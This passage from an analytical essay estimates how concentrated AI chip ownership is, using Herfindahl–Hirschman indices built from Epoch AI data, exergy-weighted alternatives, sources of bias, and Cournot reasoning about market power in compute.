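An exergy-weighted index that covers only grid electricity gives the same shares and HHI as one weighted by power, because each provider's exergy equals its power. Exergy weighting makes a difference only when the boundary moves back to the fuel or forward to the waste heat.

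No published index of compute concentration appears to weight by exergy, though researchers have applied exergy to other questions about computing. *Lifetime exergy consumption of enterprise servers* (Hannemann, Carey and colleagues, 2010) models what a server uses up from raw materials to disposal. *The Finite-Time Exergy Limit of Computation* (Potapov, 2026) studies how fast a chip can run before its own heat becomes unmanageable. The index values below are therefore illustrative and use invented sites.

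### Moving the boundary

Each row of the table compares two sites with identical chips and 100 megawatts of electricity. The two sites compute the same amount, so an index of compute would be 5,000 in every row.

| What the index counts (own calculations) | First site | Second site | HHI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity at the site | 100 MW | 100 MW | 5,000 |
| Source exergy: gas at 55% efficiency, hydropower at 90% | 189 MW | 111 MW | about 5,340 |
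| Source exergy: gas at 55%, solar panels at 20% | 189 MW | 500 MW | about 6,020 |
| Exergy after subtracting reused heat: no reuse, full reuse at 45 °C | 100 MW | 91 MW | about 5,010 |
| Energy after subtracting reused heat: no reuse, full reuse | 100 MW | 0 MW | 10,000 |

In the second row, the boundary is upstream, at the power source. A gas plant with 55% efficiency needs 100/0.55 = 182 megawatts of fuel energy. Engineers usually state this efficiency relative to the fuel's lower heating value, which excludes the heat recoverable by condensing steam in the exhaust. Natural gas has about 4% more exergy than that value, so the plant needs 189 megawatts of exergy. The hydropower plant needs 100/0.90 = 111 megawatts of exergy from falling water. The site on gas therefore has 63% of the total.

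A source-exergy index would count fuel that the electricity meter can't measure, such as the gas burned in the turbines that the operator of Colossus 2 installed across the state border in Mississippi to power the site quickly. But it would also raise or lower a site's share for reasons unrelated to its chips. If the gas plant's efficiency were 35% instead of 55%, its site would draw 297 megawatts of exergy and appear to hold 73% of the market. Most data centres also take at least some power from a grid that mixes many sources, so the analyst would have to decide which sources' fuel to attribute to each one.

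The third row assumes panels that turn 20% of the sunlight's exergy into electricity. The solar site appears more than twice as large as the gas site, even though sunlight that misses the panels would not have powered anyone else's computers. So an index of source exergy doesn't necessarily measure claims on scarce resources. Wall and Banhatti acknowledge that researchers disagree about how to use exergy to value resources and which reference environment to use.

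The last two rows move the boundary downstream to include the heat leaving the site. Nearly all of a site's 100 megawatts becomes heat, which a liquid-cooled data centre might supply to a district heating network as warm water. If the water is at 45 °C and the surroundings are at 15 °C, the exergy factor is 1 − 288/318, or about 9%. The heat therefore carries only about 9 megawatts of exergy, and selling all of it reduces the site's net exergy use to about 91 megawatts.

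Even 9% is optimistic, because it assumes the heat stays at 45 °C. Water that cools from 45 to 15 °C as it gives up its heat has an exergy factor of about 5%. The factor also depends on the weather: for heat at a constant 45 °C, it is 4.7% when the surroundings are at 30 °C and 14% when they are at 0 °C (own calculations). A fair comparison between sites in Texas and Inner Mongolia would need a common reference temperature, because otherwise a cold night could change the index.

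The best argument for subtracting exergy rather than energy here is that subtracting energy can give a working data centre a weight of zero. *A Framework for Auditing Data Center Energy Usage and Mitigating Environmental Footprint* (2021) describes energy reuse effectiveness, a standard industry measure that subtracts reused energy from a data centre's total and divides the result by the energy its IT equipment uses. A score of zero means that the site passes on all the energy it takes in. The measure is useful for running a data centre, but if it were used as a weight in an index of two sites, and one sold all its heat, the other would appear to hold all the computing capacity. The measure also doesn't account for temperature, though *Integrating Energy-Efficient Computing Research to Accelerate Energy Technology* (2024) reports from experience at an American government laboratory that hotter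 waste heat is more useful.

A data centre can also take in cooling from outside its boundary. *Planning Waste-to-Energy-Coupled AI Data Centers Through Grade-Matched Cooling and Corridor Screening* (2026) studies AI data centres that receive electricity and cooling from plants that burn waste. It values cooling by the factor *T*₀/*T*c − 1, where *T*₀ and *T*c are the absolute temperatures of the surroundings and the chilled water, and subtracts the electricity needed to run the system. With surroundings at 30 °C and water at 10 °C, the factor is 7%. A data centre that bought 100 megawatts of cooling and 100 megawatts of electricity would take in 107 megawatts of exergy (own calculation), compared with 200 megawatts if the cooling were counted at its full energy value.

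A boundary can also include manufacturing the machines. For an ordinary server with a three-year life, *Green Server Design*, by Chang, Meza and colleagues, attributes 53% of lifetime exergy use to running the machine, 27% to cooling and power delivery, and 20% to making it. They counted the running share as electricity because they knew of no practical way to recover useful work from the waste heat. If one of two otherwise identical providers replaced such servers every three years and the other every six, the first would use about 11% more exergy a year, and the HHI would be 5,014 (own calculation). The proportions for AI servers may be quite different.

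### Whether exergy is worth using

The main advantage of exergy is that its unit doesn't become obsolete. A megawatt of exergy will mean the same in 2040 as it does now, whereas H100-equivalents tie an index to one ageing chip. Exergy also puts gas, electricity, heat and cooling on one scale, according to the work each could do.

Exergy is measured in a permanent unit, but so is electricity, and electricity figures are much easier to obtain. Neither gives a permanent unit of compute. If a provider replaces the chips in a 100-megawatt site with ones that are twice as efficient, the site's compute doubles while its power and exergy stay the same, so an index based on either would miss the change.

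The more serious objection is that inefficiency increases a provider's share. Suppose two providers have equal compute, but one needs 100 megawatts to run it and the other needs 200. Weighting by exergy gives the second provider 67% of the total. That is correct for a study of pressure on energy supplies, since the second provider uses twice as much, but not for a study of who could train the most powerful AI.

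No physical law sets a fixed ratio between energy and computation that would make exergy a measure of capability. Landauer's limit is the theoretical minimum energy needed to erase one bit of information, about 3 × 10^−21 joules at room temperature. An H100 running at its peak 8-bit speed and its rated power of 700 watts uses about 3.5 × 10^−13 joules per operation, more than 100 million times as much (own calculation). Even if each operation erased a hundred bits, the chip would still use about a million times the minimum.

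Current chips operate so far above the Landauer limit that two can differ greatly in efficiency without either coming near it. Perrier (2025), in *Watts-Per-Intelligence*, illustrates this with one algorithm on three kinds of hardware, which lose different amounts of energy to moving data and other overheads. Takahashi and Hayashi (2026), in *Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence*, describe Landauer-scale limits as conceptual yardsticks far beyond current hardware and insist that comparisons of information per joule need an explicit boundary.

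When chip counts are missing, IT power multiplied by an estimate of each provider's efficiency is a better weight for an index of compute than source exergy. Source exergy is more useful for showing which companies' data centres are using a region's energy, though even then it would help to give separate totals for gas, falling water and sunlight, because one can be scarce when the others are not.

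## Calculating the index from incomplete data

No public source lists every owner of AI chips, so an index of ownership has to combine estimates for the largest companies with an assumption about everyone else. The estimate here uses Epoch AI's ownership data for the end of 2025, which assign each chip to the company that controls it and weight it by peak 8-bit speed. Some later figures exist, but Epoch AI left the first quarter of 2026 out of its series on hyperscalers because the data weren't final.

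### Five named owners

Epoch AI puts Google's holding at around 5 million H100-equivalents, roughly 25% of the world total. It shows the other companies' totals in charts, and Network World's *Google owns the most AI compute, and it built it its way* (2026) gives them as numbers: just under 3.5 million for Microsoft, about 2.5 million for Amazon, 2.25 million for Meta and just over 1 million for Oracle. The five rounded figures add up to 14.25 million. Epoch AI says these companies own 71% of the world's AI compute, so the world total must be 14.25/0.71, or about 20.1 million, which agrees with the "around 20 million" in its other work.

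| Owner | Million H100-equivalents | Share (own calculation) | Share squared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 5.0 | 24.9% | 621 |
| Microsoft | 3.5 | 17.4% | 304 |
| Amazon | 2.5 | 12.5% | 155 |
| Meta | 2.25 | 11.2% | 126 |
| Oracle | 1.0 | 5.0% | 25 |
| All five | 14.25 | 71.0% | about 1,230 |

Google's share accounts for half of the 1,230 points. If the five estimates are right, the index is at least 1,230, because the remaining owners can only add to it.

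### The other 29%

How much they add depends on how the remaining 29% is divided. The table tries three assumptions.

| Who owns the other 29% (own calculations) | Points added | HHI | Effective number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Many tiny owners | about 0 | about 1,230 | 8.1 |
| Owners no larger than Oracle | up to 141 | up to about 1,370 | 7.3 |
| One single owner | 841 | about 2,070 | 4.8 |

The middle row is the worst case under its assumption. It fits in as many Oracle-sized owners as possible, which is five, and gives the last 4% to a sixth. A shortcut gives nearly the same answer. If no unnamed owner has a share above *m*, then each squared share is at most *m* times the share itself, and so

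$$\sum_{\text{unnamed}} s_i^2 \le m \sum_{\text{unnamed}} s_i = mR$$

where *R* is the residual. With *m* at 5% and *R* at 29%, the limit is 145 points. An analyst therefore doesn't need a full list of small owners, only a good idea of how big the largest of them could be.

The full range, 1,230 to 2,070, includes the US threshold of 1,800 for a highly concentrated market. But to reach that threshold, the unnamed owners would have to add 570 points to the minimum of 1,230. Even if only two companies shared the whole residual, the larger would need 23% of the world's AI compute, or about 4.6 million H100-equivalents (own calculation). A company with that much compute would be almost as large as Google and is unlikely to have gone unnoticed.

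The residual adds far more uncertainty to an index that gives small owners more weight. At α = 1, the entropy-based effective number depends heavily on how many unnamed owners there are. The next table shows this by dividing the 29% equally among different numbers of unnamed owners.

| Number of equal unnamed owners (own calculations) | Effective number at α = 2 (HHI) | Effective number at α = 1 (entropy) |
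|---|---|---|
| 6 | 7.3 | 8.9 |
| 100 | 8.1 | 20 |
| 1,000 | 8.1 | 39 |

Nobody knows whether the true number is nearer 100 or 1,000, so the entropy figure for this market is close to a guess. Checking a trend at α = 1 is still worthwhile, but only if the analyst divides the residual using the same rule every year.

### Testing the middle assumption

If any unnamed owner is larger than Oracle, it is most likely CoreWeave, xAI or one of the big Chinese technology companies. Epoch AI's *Methodology* for the ownership data gives estimates for CoreWeave and xAI.

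CoreWeave had about 852,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, including chips waiting for power, with a 90% interval of 811,000 to 866,000. Epoch AI thinks it was probably the sixth-largest owner of Nvidia compute. xAI's two Colossus sites had about 550,000. Both totals are below Oracle's 1 million. Tesla, another company in the residual, told investors it had 120,000 in September 2025.

Chinese companies together owned just over 5% of the world's compute through official purchases, about as much as Oracle, so one of them could match Oracle only by owning nearly all of that share. PC Gamer (2024) reports estimates by the research firm Omdia that ByteDance and Tencent each ordered about 230,000 Nvidia Hopper chips in 2024, more than Meta, Amazon or Google. These counts overstate the two companies' relative capacity because the chips were cut-down models that complied with export controls.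 If all were H20s, which have 15% of an H100's peak speed, each company's order came to about 35,000 H100-equivalents, or 0.2% of the world total (own calculation).

Smuggling makes the Chinese figures less certain. Epoch AI estimates that between 300,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents reached mainland China in breach of American export controls in 2024 and 2025. At the top of that range, Chinese companies would hold about 2.6 million, and one with roughly 40% of that total could exceed Oracle. It seems unlikely that one company holds so much, but the evidence doesn't rule it out. The effect on the index would be modest. If the largest unnamed owner had 7.5% of the world's compute instead of 5%, the residual could add at most about 210 points, for an HHI of 1,440 (own calculation).

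Counting the known owners separately narrows the range. CoreWeave, xAI and Tesla have shares of 4.2%, 2.7% and 0.6%, which together add 26 points and raise the minimum to about 1,260. If no owner in the remaining 21% is larger than CoreWeave, the maximum falls to about 1,350. The best central estimate is therefore an HHI of 1,260 to 1,350, equivalent to between 7.4 and 7.9 equal owners (own calculations). The lower half of this range is more likely, because CoreWeave has cited an outside estimate that it is bigger than the next 15 American and European neoclouds combined, which would leave few other large fleets to find.

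### Why "China" is not a firm

Epoch AI puts all official purchases by companies in mainland China in one category. Its *FAQ* explains that the label covers companies based there and doesn't mean that the Chinese government owns the chips. Squaring the category's share would treat ByteDance, Tencent and every other buyer as a single owner.

Counting Chinese companies as one owner would cause only a small error if the data covered official purchases alone, because a 5% share adds just 25 points to the index. The error grows quickly once smuggled chips are included. At the high estimate, Chinese companies have about 13% of the world's compute, which adds roughly 170 points if they are counted as one owner but only 34 if five companies hold equal shares (own calculation). An analyst who added smuggled chips to the data might then report a jump in concentration that came mostly from grouping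 the companies together.

The chips smuggled into China don't change the world total, because Nvidia's sales already include them. Epoch AI assumes that none of them came from the hyperscalers, CoreWeave or xAI, so they were already in its "Other" category. Counting them as Chinese moves them out of that category and doesn't change any named company's share.

An analyst also shouldn't square the share for "sovereign AI", because the category covers many owners. Nvidia uses the term for projects that governments outside the United States support. These projects brought in 15% of its data centre revenue in 2025. Companies own most of them, and Nvidia lists customers in Canada, France, the Netherlands, Singapore and the United Kingdom. Many of these customers are probably neoclouds, so listing both sovereign AI and neoclouds as owners would also count some chips twice.

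### How Epoch AI infers who owns the chips

The estimates for the five hyperscalers start with the revenue that chipmakers report. Epoch AI divides this revenue by estimated prices to get the number of chips sold, and then has to work out who bought them.

For Nvidia, the main clue is what the company tells investors about its largest customers. In most quarters of 2025, it said that "large cloud service providers" accounted for about half of its data centre revenue. Epoch AI takes this to mean Microsoft, Amazon, Google and Oracle. For the quarter ending in January 2026, Nvidia instead said that "hyperscalers", a group that also includes Meta, accounted for slightly over half. Because the second figure also covers Meta, it implies a smaller share for the big buyers than the first.

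Epoch AI splits this revenue between companies using analysts' estimates. Bloomberg's analysts put Microsoft at 19% of Nvidia's total revenue, Meta at 9.3%, Amazon at 7.5% and Google's parent, Alphabet, at 5.6%. Epoch AI averages these figures with others derived from Omdia's chip counts, then divides by 0.88, because data centre products made up about 88% of Nvidia's revenue. Microsoft's 19% becomes roughly 21% of data centre revenue.

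The analysts' figures mostly describe 2024, so estimating each company's share of Nvidia's sales in 2025 takes more judgement. Epoch AI raised Meta's share from 11% to about 13%, because otherwise Nvidia chips would have made up a shrinking part of Meta's capital spending in a year when Meta was investing heavily in AI. For Oracle, Epoch AI had only one analyst's estimate, for 2024, and relied on Oracle's capital spending, which was about half of Meta's. It estimated Oracle's 2025 share at 7 to 8%.

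Hyperscalers also pay less per chip. If they make up a fraction *h* of the market and get a discount *d*, each dollar buys them more chips than the average price implies, by a factor of

$$\frac{1 - hd}{1 - d}$$

With half the market and a discount of 5 to 10%, this is between 1.03 and 1.06, and Epoch AI increases their chip counts accordingly.

Epoch AI combines the ranges of all the inputs through Monte Carlo simulation. A computer draws a random value for each input from its range, calculates the result, and repeats this thousands of times. Epoch AI publishes the median result, with the 5th and 95th percentiles as the bounds of a 90% interval.

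The other chips need different methods. Epoch AI assigns all TPUs sold through 2025 to Google and all of Amazon's in-house chips to Amazon, so there is very little uncertainty about who had them, but some about how many were made. For AMD's chips, the uncertainty is mostly about who had them. Omdia estimated that Meta bought about half of AMD's MI300X chips in 2024, and Epoch AI extends this estimate to 2025 with a range of 30 to 60%.

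The estimate for CoreWeave is the most precise because the company publishes the most data. It disclosed 250,000 chips and 360 megawatts of power at the end of 2024, and 850 megawatts a year later. Epoch AI converted the added power into a number of chips using Nvidia's sales mix. As a check, it calculated that the fleet should have earned $4.93 billion at typical rental prices. CoreWeave's actual revenue was $5.1 billion.

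Epoch AI doesn't count Nvidia's inventory, which was $21 billion at the end of 2025, about 30% of a recent quarter's sales. Leaving out chips that nobody has bought seems right for an index of ownership. The data don't credit Chinese companies with the compute they rent abroad, because the ownership rule assigns it to the cloud company.

### Which errors matter

If Epoch AI had overestimated every fleet by 20%, the shares and the index would still be right, because each holding and the total would be too high by the same proportion. Errors that affect only some fleets don't fully cancel. Suppose there were 10% more of every chip except Google's TPUs than Epoch AI estimates. Google's share would fall to 23.5%, the other companies' shares would rise slightly, and the five companies' contribution to the index would drop from 1,230 to 1,186 (own calculation).

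A higher Nvidia total would raise the estimates for many owners at once, so two companies' intervals may overlap even when it is clear which has more Nvidia compute. Drawing each company's holding independently from its published interval would therefore exaggerate the uncertainty about their ranking.

An error in one company's fleet changes the index by an amount that depends on its size. If company *i*'s capacity is too low by a small fraction ε, correcting it changes the index by about

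$$\Delta \text{HHI} \approx 2\varepsilon s_i \left(s_i - \frac{\text{HHI}}{100}\right)$$

with the share in percent. The second term appears because a larger fleet also enlarges the total, which shrinks everybody's share. At an HHI of 1,230, the dividing line is a share of 12.3%. Extra chips raise the index if they belong to a company above the line and lower it if they belong to one below. One percent more compute adds about 6 points for Google and takes away about 1 for Oracle (own calculation).

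An accurate estimate therefore matters most for Google. Epoch AI's median estimate for Google's TPUs is almost 4 million H100-equivalents, with an interval of 3.1 to 4.5 million. With everything else held fixed, the five companies would contribute 1,126 points to the index at the bottom of that interval and 1,295 at the top (own calculation). That spread of about 170 points is larger than the difference between assuming the residual is held by tiny owners and assuming it is held by Oracle-sized ones.

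Amazon, with 12.5%, is almost exactly on the line. In March 2026, Epoch AI cut its estimate of Trainium2 chips from about 2.5 million to 1.4 million because of new disclosures from Amazon (Epoch AI, *Changelog* for its chip sales data, 2026). The old figure would have given Amazon about 0.74 million more H100-equivalents and a share of 15.6%, but it would have raised the five companies' contribution to the index only from 1,230 to 1,243 (own calculation). A large error in one company's share can barely change the index, which is another reason to publish the shares.

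An error in the residual affects the index by changing the total, and so the share of every named company. Epoch AI's *Changelog* (2026) for the ownership data records the correction of the double count of Oracle's chips, which had inflated only the "Other" category. The correction reduced the total and raised the five companies' contribution to the index from about 1,116 to 1,230 (own calculation). In a Substack post about its new ownership data, Epoch AI put the five companies' share of the world's compute at about two-thirds, close to the 68% that the uncorrected total implies (own calculation).

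### The upward bias from noise

Random errors also raise the index on average, even if they are as likely to be too high as too low. Write each estimated share as the true share plus an error, ŝ = *s* + *e*, where the error averages zero. Squaring gives *s*² + 2*se* + *e*². The middle term averages zero, but the last can't be negative, and its average is the variance of the estimate. Adding up across owners,

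$$E\left[\sum_i \hat s_i^2\right] = \sum_i s_i^2 + \sum_i \text{Var}(\hat s_i)$$

If each of the five hyperscalers' shares has a standard error of 2 percentage points, the bias is 5 × 2² = 20 index points. Two points is a reasonable allowance because Google's share ranges from 21.4 to 26.7% across the TPU interval, which corresponds to a standard error of about 1.6 points if the errors are normally distributed (own calculation).

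Twenty points is small compared with the 841 that the residual could add in the extreme case. The error in any single estimate of the index is a bigger concern. With the same standard errors, and assuming the five errors are independent, the index has a standard error of about 2 × 2 × √1,230, or 140 points (own calculation). A change of 50 points from one year to the next could easily be noise, unless the errors in both years are nearly the same.

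An analyst also should not automatically subtract the 20 points. The formula applies when estimates scatter around a known true value, whereas a Monte Carlo model generates possible true values around a central estimate. If the model is sound, the average HHI across its draws really is about 20 points above the HHI of the average shares. The simplest solution is to calculate the index separately in each draw and publish the range. Epoch AI has released its code, so this is possible for the companies it models.

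The bias is more serious when there are many small owners. For 100 owners with 1% each, the true HHI is 100. If each share had a standard error of half a percentage point, the expected estimate would be 125.

### Why a survey of large sites can mislead

The alternative to using financial data is to locate AI data centres, as Epoch AI does in its survey. Liang (2026) reported in *US dominates world's largest AI data centers* that in July 2026 the survey covered more than 60 sites with about 12 million H100-equivalents, roughly 27% of the world's deployed AI compute.

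Incomplete data biases the shares when a survey covers a larger fraction of some owners' compute than of others'. If it covered only 27% of every owner's compute, each owner's share of the surveyed compute would still be correct. If *s*ᵢ is owner *i*'s true share, *c*ᵢ is the fraction of that owner's compute that the survey covers, and *c̄* is the fraction it covers overall, the owner's share of the surveyed compute is *s*ᵢ*c*ᵢ/*c̄*.

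Large sites are easier to find, and the largest owners probably have more of them. The example with four invented providers shows what could happen in a survey that also finds 27% of all compute.

| Provider (own calculations) | True share | Fraction of its compute found | Share of surveyed compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest | 40% | 40% | 59% |
| Second | 30% | 25% | 28% |
| Third | 20% | 15% | 11% |
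| Smallest | 10% | 5% | 2% |

The true HHI is 3,000, but the survey's is about 4,410.

The bias may not always go this way. According to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, the survey prioritises sites by computing capacity and may miss many below 100 megawatts, which probably makes small owners look smaller than they are. But it also leaves out most data centres that opened before 2024, which could reduce the measured share of companies with large older fleets. Epoch AI's cooling model doesn't work on Amazon's standard buildings, which have no obvious cooling fans outside, though each can hold tens of thousands of Trainium chips. The survey also accepts smaller sites outside the United States to make its coverage more global, so its inclusion rules differ by country.

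Coverage has also changed quickly. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* put it at 44% across 86 sites in September 2026, and the figure had risen to 46% by 3 December. Comparing a survey-based index from July with one from September would mix real changes in ownership with the effect of adding sites to the survey.

Using the estimated world total instead of the survey's own total avoids inflating the shares, but it adds uncertainty about how much of the world's compute the survey covers. The 90% interval for December is 30 to 79%. A company with 10% of the surveyed compute would therefore have between 3 and 8% of the world's from those sites alone, and the square of its share could vary almost sevenfold (own calculation).

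The survey isn't a fully independent check on the ownership data either, because when Epoch AI doesn't know which chips a site contains, it infers them from the company's purchases in that data. The survey is more useful for spotting an owner that has become too large to leave in the residual. In late November 2026, Colossus 2 had 1,475,000 H100-equivalents, more than Oracle's whole fleet at the end of 2025, so an index for 2026 should give SpaceX its own line.

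### Is the hyperscalers' share still rising?

The five hyperscalers' combined share rose from 63% in the first quarter of 2024 to 71% at the end of 2025. If each company's portion of that combined share had stayed constant, their contribution to the HHI would have risen from about 970 to 1,230 (own calculation). Epoch AI starts the series in 2024 because it has tracked TPUs only since 2023 and totals based on less than a year of earlier data are unstable.

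We can estimate the hyperscalers' share of purchases from the rise in their share of the stock. If the world's AI compute grew 3.3-fold a year, as Emberson estimates in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*, the stock grew about eightfold over the seven quarters, and the hyperscalers must have bought about 72% of the compute added (own calculation). By the end of that period, their share of the stock had nearly reached their share of purchases, so it could rise much further only if they bought an even larger part of new supply.

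The latest evidence suggests that they didn't. Nvidia said other customers led its growth in the quarter ending in January 2026, and Epoch AI lowered the five companies' combined share of its data centre revenue to 53% for that quarter. Because the five buy at a discount, that is about 56% of the chips. If Nvidia supplied 66% of new compute and the five had also bought every other maker's chips, they would have had about 71% of the total (own calculation). They can't have bought them all, because Huawei's chips went to Chinese customers.

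Anthropic's purchases will also lower the hyperscalers' share. Broadcom, which supplies Google's TPUs, expected to deliver a gigawatt of them to Anthropic in 2026. Epoch AI converts this to roughly 600,000 chips, or 10 to 20% of the year's TPU production. They would equal about 1.4 million H100s, around 2% of the world's stock at the end of 2026 if that stock keeps growing 3.3-fold a year. If Google would otherwise have had 25% of the stock, moving 2 percentage points to Anthropic would lower the HHI by 2 × 23 × 2 = 92 points (own calculations). Klein (2026) writes in *The Changing Shape of the U.S. AI Capex Boom* that the labs "are becoming hyperscalers".

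So the rise may have stopped at around 71%, but no finished series yet covers 2026. This gap is serious because, if growth continued at the same rate, about two-thirds of the AI compute in place in late November 2026 was added after the date of this estimate (own calculation).

### What to publish with an index

A published index should give enough information for others to recalculate it under different assumptions. The most useful item is the list of named owners with their capacities, because readers can then change the weight or merge two companies without the analyst's help. The second most useful is the size of the residual, with the largest share that the analyst allowed any one owner in it. An index that drops the residual and rescales the named owners to 100% deserves particular suspicion. For the five hyperscalers, that would raise the HHI from 1,230 to about 2,440 (own calculation: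 1,230/0.71²).

The publisher should also state the assignment rule, the weight, the date of the holdings and the version of the data. The version matters because a correction can move the index as much as a year of real change. When Epoch AI revises its data, anyone with an older index should recalculate the earlier years instead of just adding a new point to the old series. Epoch AI's *Data on AI Chip Owners* (2026) makes this fairly easy, since anyone may download and reuse the data with credit to the source.

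A suitable entry for this section's estimate would be: "HHI of AI chip ownership, end of 2025: 1,260 to 1,350, by controlling company and peak 8-bit speed; 21% of compute unassigned, with no unassigned owner above 4.2%; range does not account for errors in the named holdings." The last clause is essential because the uncertainty about Google's TPUs alone is wider than the range.

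## Whether a concentrated provider list means market power

The ownership index for the end of 2025 is 1,260 to 1,350, well below the American threshold of 1,800. This does not by itself show that no owner of AI chips has much market power, which is the ability to keep prices above the cost of supply without losing so many customers that the higher price becomes unprofitable. That conclusion requires several other premises, as does the opposite conclusion from a high index, and most of these premises fit compute badly.

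### From shares to margins

The usual link between the HHI and prices comes from a model that the French mathematician Antoine Augustin Cournot published in 1838. Several firms sell an identical product. Each chooses how much to sell, taking the others' quantities as given, and the total quantity determines the price. Suppose firm *i* sells *q*ᵢ units, all firms together sell *Q*, the price is *P*, and one more unit would cost the firm *c*ᵢ. Selling that unit brings in *P*, but it also slightly lowers the price of every unit the firm already sells. The firm expands until the extra revenue equals the extra cost:

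$$P + q_i \frac{dP}{dQ} = c_i$$

Let ε be the elasticity of demand, the percentage by which purchases fall when the price rises by 1%. Dividing by *P* and rearranging gives each firm's margin, with its share *s*ᵢ written as a fraction:

$$\frac{P - c_i}{P} = \frac{s_i}{\varepsilon}$$

Larger firms have higher margins because they have more to lose from a lower price. Multiplying each firm's margin by its share and adding up gives the average margin:

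$$\sum_i s_i\,\frac{P - c_i}{P} = \frac{\sum_i s_i^2}{\varepsilon} = \frac{\text{HHI}/10{,}000}{\varepsilon}$$

If the four invented providers face an elasticity of 1.5, their average margin is 0.3/1.5 = 20%, ranging from 27% for the largest to 7% for the smallest. With an elasticity of 3, the average is 10% (own calculations). Doubling the elasticity lowers the average margin as much as halving the HHI would, so an analyst who knows only the index can't work out the margin.

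Even a correct margin is easy to misread, because running an installed chip for another hour costs little more than the electricity. An H100 and its share of the facility draw about 1.4 kilowatts, which costs 11 cents an hour at an assumed 8 cents per kilowatt-hour. If the chip rents for $2 an hour, the margin is 94% (own calculation), but much of that pays for the chip and the building. David Kreps and José Scheinkman showed in 1983 that firms that first build capacity and then compete on price can, under certain conditions, end up at Cournot's result. Cournot's model therefore suits compute better if the "quantity" is the capacity companies build. The cost of one more unit then includes the chip, and the margin is far smaller.

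### Does compute fit the model?

The Cournot model assumes that firms sell identical products, but cloud providers do not. *Cloud services market investigation* (2025), by Britain's Competition and Markets Authority, found that providers' features and interfaces differ so much that customers struggle to compare or combine them. Providers also charge egress fees, which customers pay to move their data out. Less than 1% of customers switch provider each year. A provider with a small share could therefore have considerable power over its existing customers, which the Cournot formula would not measure.

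Developers of large AI models may be harder to lock in. Anthropic, for example, uses chips from Amazon, Google and SpaceX. The CMA notes that a small number of customers, mainly these developers, use AI chips in the cloud, so evidence about ordinary businesses doesn't necessarily apply to them.

The model also covers only the compute that firms sell, whereas an ownership index counts all the compute they hold. If the largest provider in the invented example keeps its whole fleet for its own use, the HHI of rentable compute is 3,889, and the average margin at an elasticity of 1.5 rises from 20% to 26% (own calculation). But that fleet can still restrain prices if its owner might start renting it out, as SpaceX did in May 2026.

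The result also depends on how the market is defined. The CMA publishes ranges of shares for the UK and the European Economic Area (EEA) combined. It distinguishes infrastructure, such as raw processing and storage, from platform services, which customers use to build and run applications. *AWS and Azure Face Scrutiny as EU Extends DMA Oversight* (Kirkwood, 2026) gives worldwide shares for the whole cloud sector. The table shows possible HHI values based on these shares, assuming that no other seller is larger than Google.

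| Market | Amazon | Microsoft | Google | Possible HHI (own calculations) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Infrastructure, UK and EEA, 2024 | 30–40% | 30–40% | 5–10% | 1,825 to 3,400 |
| Platform services, UK and EEA, 2024 | 10–20% | 20–30% | 5–10% | 525 to 1,800 |
| Cloud, worldwide | 28% | 21% | 14% | 1,421 to 1,894 |

The worldwide figure could reach the top of its range only if there were two more sellers as big as Google, so it is probably near the bottom. The market therefore looks highly concentrated for European infrastructure but only moderately concentrated worldwide, even though the companies are the same.

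None of these markets is AI compute. The CMA concluded that infrastructure built on AI chips is not a substitute for other cloud infrastructure. The market for AI compute may itself need to be divided, because a provider that can run models for users may not have a cluster large enough to train a frontier model. Copenhagen Economics' *Compute for Gen AI* (2025), which Amazon Web Services (AWS) commissioned, counts more than 100 providers but acknowledges that their services may not all be substitutes for one another.

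Long contracts cause a different problem. If a provider has already sold *f*ᵢ units at fixed prices, a lower market price costs it money only on the rest, and its margin becomes

$$\frac{P - c_i}{P} = \frac{q_i - f_i}{\varepsilon\, Q}$$

If all four invented providers have sold 80% of their output this way, the average margin falls from 20% to 4% (own calculation). The economists Blaise Allaz and Jean-Luc Vila made the general argument in 1993 that selling ahead makes such markets more competitive. But if the three largest providers have leased out everything for five years and only the smallest has chips free, a newcomer faces a monopoly, even though the HHI of all capacity is still 3,000. Existing customers will also have to negotiate new prices when their leases end.

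### Concentration without harm

Three articles in a 2019 issue of the *Journal of Economic Perspectives* explained why concentration is poor evidence of market power. Steven Berry, Martin Gaynor and Fiona Scott Morton argued that concentration and prices both result from underlying conditions such as costs, demand and the difficulty of entry, so a correlation between them doesn't show that one causes the other. Chad Syverson pointed out that stronger competition can itself raise concentration, because customers who can switch more easily move to the cheapest firms, which then grow. Carl Shapiro warned that the industry categories in national statistics are often much broader than the markets in which firms compete.

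Efficiency can raise the HHI while customers benefit. In a simple example, two providers sell compute, and the price in dollars is 100 minus the total number of units they sell. At first, each unit costs either provider $40. One then designs a cheaper chip, which cuts its cost to $10 per unit. Cournot's model gives these results.

| Own calculations | Equal costs | After one provider cuts its cost |
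|---|---|---|
| Units sold by each | 20 and 20 | 40 and 10 |
| Price | $60 | $50 |
| HHI | 5,000 | 6,800 |
| Average margin | 33% | 68% |

In this example, the HHI rises by 1,800 points and the average margin doubles, yet customers pay less and buy more. The formula linking concentration to margins holds exactly, but higher margins don't necessarily mean higher prices. Something similar may be happening with Google, which gets computing capacity from its own chips at a much lower cost than Nvidia's customers do.

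Efficient providers can still have market power, and a company that earned its position fairly may be able to overcharge later. According to the CMA, large cloud providers have lower average costs than small ones, and their investment can benefit customers while also discouraging rivals from entering.

Defenders of the HHI reply that it is only a screen, because companies whose merger exceeds the American thresholds can still present evidence that it is harmless. Shapiro favoured stricter merger control despite his doubts about broad statistics. The screening argument is a good defence of the HHI in merger cases, but it gives less support to an index of who owns compute. In a 2022 article on merger thresholds, Volker Nocke and Michael Whinston found a sound basis for screening mergers by how much they raise the HHI, but not by its level, which is all that an ownership index for a single year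 provides.

### When the market can't do without one provider

Researchers often apply the HHI to electricity too. Duke University's Nicholas Institute calculates it from the generating capacity that utilities own in each US state, and gets values from 145 in Texas to 8,582 in Tennessee. But an index based on capacity doesn't change with demand, even on the hottest afternoon of the year, when the grid may need nearly every plant.

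California's grid operator developed a measure that takes demand into account, the residual supply index, after the state's electricity crisis of 2000 and 2001. It divides the capacity that would remain without one provider by total demand:

$$\text{RSI}_i = \frac{K - k_i}{D}$$

Here *K* is total capacity, *k*ᵢ is the provider's capacity and *D* is demand. If the result is below 1, the other providers can't meet demand, and the provider is pivotal. Some customers must then buy from it at almost any price it asks.

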